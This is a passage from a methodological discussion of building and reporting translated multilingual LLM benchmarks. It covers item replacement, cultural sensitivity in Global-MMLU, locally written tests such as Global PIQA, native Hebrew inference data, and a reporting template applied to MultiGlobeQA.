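Dropping questions that fail the check also changes the mix of questions that remain. In Lee's study, three of the 14 questions on following instructions failed the first check in Hindi. Lee replaced two and had the third translated again. Because the replacements also applied to English and Korean, all three languages now contain only questions that can be translated acceptably into Hindi, and Lee warns that the Hindi scores on them are probably too favourable. To limit this effect, Lee allowed at most five replacements per type of task and did not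 allow repeatedly drawing new questions until one passed. Other benchmark builders could easily adopt the same limit.

When items remain in dispute, the most honest solution is to report results with and without them. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a translated test in which models have to combine facts from several paragraphs, does this. An audit flagged 439 of its 7,405 validation items for structural faults. The paper keeps them in the released file with a warning label and reports scores both ways. Leaving them out changed the scores by about half a point at most, and the main comparisons between language conditions by at most 0.22 points. Those faults therefore can't explain the differences the paper reports. Mistranslations in the other 6,966 items still could, since the audit didn't check meaning.

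When two annotators check the items, there may be more than one sensible way to exclude some of them. For the *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, a builder could report one score for all items, one without the eight that both annotators marked as undecidable, and one without the 120 that at least one of them marked. If one model leads another on all three scores, the annotators' disagreement doesn't affect their order.

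### Questions that no translation can mend

One ARC question is about why it rains so little in Nevada. Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt that a question on this subject belongs in an Icelandic test, however well it is translated, so editing can't solve the problem.

Global-MMLU contains the best-known attempt to label culturally sensitive questions. Singh and colleagues sampled 2,850 MMLU questions, and at least three of their 200 annotators read each one. They labelled a question culturally sensitive if at least half of its readers said that it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. In total, 792 questions (28%) met this threshold. The sample takes 50 questions from each subject regardless of the subject's size, so 28% is an average over subjects, and the share in the full test may be different.

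Annotators labelled 442 of 650 humanities questions as culturally sensitive, but only 23 of 950 questions in science, technology and mathematics. Of the questions tied to a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Annotators agreed completely on the anatomy questions and least on "moral scenarios", a subject whose instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

The team then ranked 14 models on the whole sample, on its culturally sensitive questions and on the remaining questions. The ranking on the culturally sensitive questions differed from the whole-sample ranking by an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, compared with 3.4 for the remaining questions. Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural content distorts rankings, and recommend reporting results for the two sets separately.

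The recommendation is sound, but the comparison exaggerates the role of culture. The culturally neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the ranking on the whole sample. The 792 sensitive questions would produce more rank changes even if they were selected at random. They also come mostly from the humanities, so a model that is good at history and weak at physics will move up for reasons unrelated to culture.

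The mix of subjects seems to affect the scores. On the full sample, models did better on the sensitive questions, which the researchers attribute to the subjects those questions come from. On a smaller version with 200 sensitive and 200 neutral questions, models did worse on the sensitive ones. A fairer test would compare sensitive and neutral questions within the same subject, and compare the rank changes with those in random samples of the same size.

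### Translating or writing anew

If many of the questions are about the wrong country, benchmark builders may prefer to write new ones. For *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed questions in 136 language varieties, almost always writing their own instead of translating. The official version has 100 questions per variety, and about 60% of them concern local food, customs or other local matters.

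Questions written separately for each language come closer to what its speakers know and care about. But because the questions differ, a low score in one language may only mean that its questions are harder. The question sets are also small, which makes scores imprecise. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%.

The benchmark therefore also has a parallel part, with 103 questions that avoid local references, translated into 131 varieties. Languages can be compared item by item on this part, but it leaves out the local knowledge that was the reason for the project. Scores on the two parts shouldn't be compared with each other, because the local questions have two answer options and the parallel ones have four, so a model that guesses scores 50% on the local part and 25% on the parallel part.

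Reusing existing datasets is a cheaper way to get native text. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, built a Hebrew inference test from existing Hebrew datasets. For example, a language model turned a question and its known answer into a statement that follows from the source passage. Changing a name or number in that statement gave a contradiction, and a similar sentence from another document gave a neutral pair. Two native speakers labelled 315 of the pairs and reached a kappa of .763. They could mark a sentence as incoherent instead of having to choose an inference label.

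Keinan and Tsarfaty then trained models on translated Hebrew data and tested them on the native pairs. Of the six generative models, the three with the lowest initial scores improved by 0.01 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the three strongest lost 0.26 to 0.29. They conclude that translated and native data can't reliably replace each other.

That conclusion holds for these datasets, but it doesn't show that translation caused the losses. Most of the losses were on neutral pairs, which in the native test come from an unusual automatic method. The strong models may have learned a different definition of "neutral" from the translated data, and the same mismatch could arise between two datasets written in Hebrew. A cleaner experiment would build both tests by the same method and translate only one.

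The evidence that local tests match human judgement better has a similar weakness. Thellmann and colleagues point out that the large survey behind this claim doesn't control for the models' general strength, and strong models tend to do well on everything.

The choice depends on the claim the builder wants to make. To show that a model is worse in Telugu than in English, the builder needs the same questions in both languages, preferably without the culturally sensitive ones. To show that a model is useful to people in Iceland, the builder should use questions from Iceland, and school exams are a good source. Translated tests rank models much as local exams do for ordinary school subjects, so writing new questions adds most where local knowledge matters.

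### A reporting template

Users can judge a translated benchmark only if they know how its builders made and checked it. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for multilingual evaluation that covers whether the builders have estimated, reported and tried to improve translation quality.

One of their experiments shows why a benchmark report should name the translation system. Several systems translated prompts in five languages into another language and back, and GPT-4o compared two models' replies. On the original prompts, Aya Expanse 8B's win rate was on average 18 percentage points higher than Gemma 2 9B's. The lead was 20 points after translation by Google Translate, but 32 after translation by Aya Expanse 32B, a larger model from the same family as Aya Expanse 8B. Poor translation alone doesn't explain this, because another system with slightly lower quality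 scores produced a lead of 26 points. This is another reason to translate with a model that the benchmark won't rank.

The template below goes further into translation than the checklist does. MultiGlobeQA fills in most of it.

| What to report | MultiGlobeQA | What a user would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Translation system and version | Google Cloud Translation Advanced, v3 | The date, since online services change |
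| Text sent to the system | 315 templates, with the gaps for names protected | – |
| Sample reviewed | All templates in all 16 languages | A sample of finished questions |
| Annotators | Two per language, mostly graduate students, highly proficient in both languages | How many are native speakers |
| Question asked | Correct, needs better phrasing, or incorrect, beside the English | A judgement made without the English |
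| Combining rule | Stricter label wins, and a model chooses between differing corrections | – |
| Agreement | Raw 49% to 91%, alpha −.10 to .69 | Confidence intervals |
| Rejections | 8% to 61% of judgements, depending on the language | Each annotator's own rate |
| Edits | People corrected 13% to 78% of the templates, and models edited 16% of the finished questions | A human check of the models' edits |
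| Dataset version | Public data and code, in a large and a small version | A version number and a list of changes |

The most important gap is that the annotators approved templates rather than finished questions. Inserting names into the templates creates new errors, such as a French article of the wrong gender. Three language models corrected those errors, and two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 27B, are also among the models that the benchmark tests. Any advantage this gives them is probably small, because the edits cover only the grammar around the names. Native speakers could check the finished questions by reading 100 per language, including some that the models edited and some that they left unchanged.
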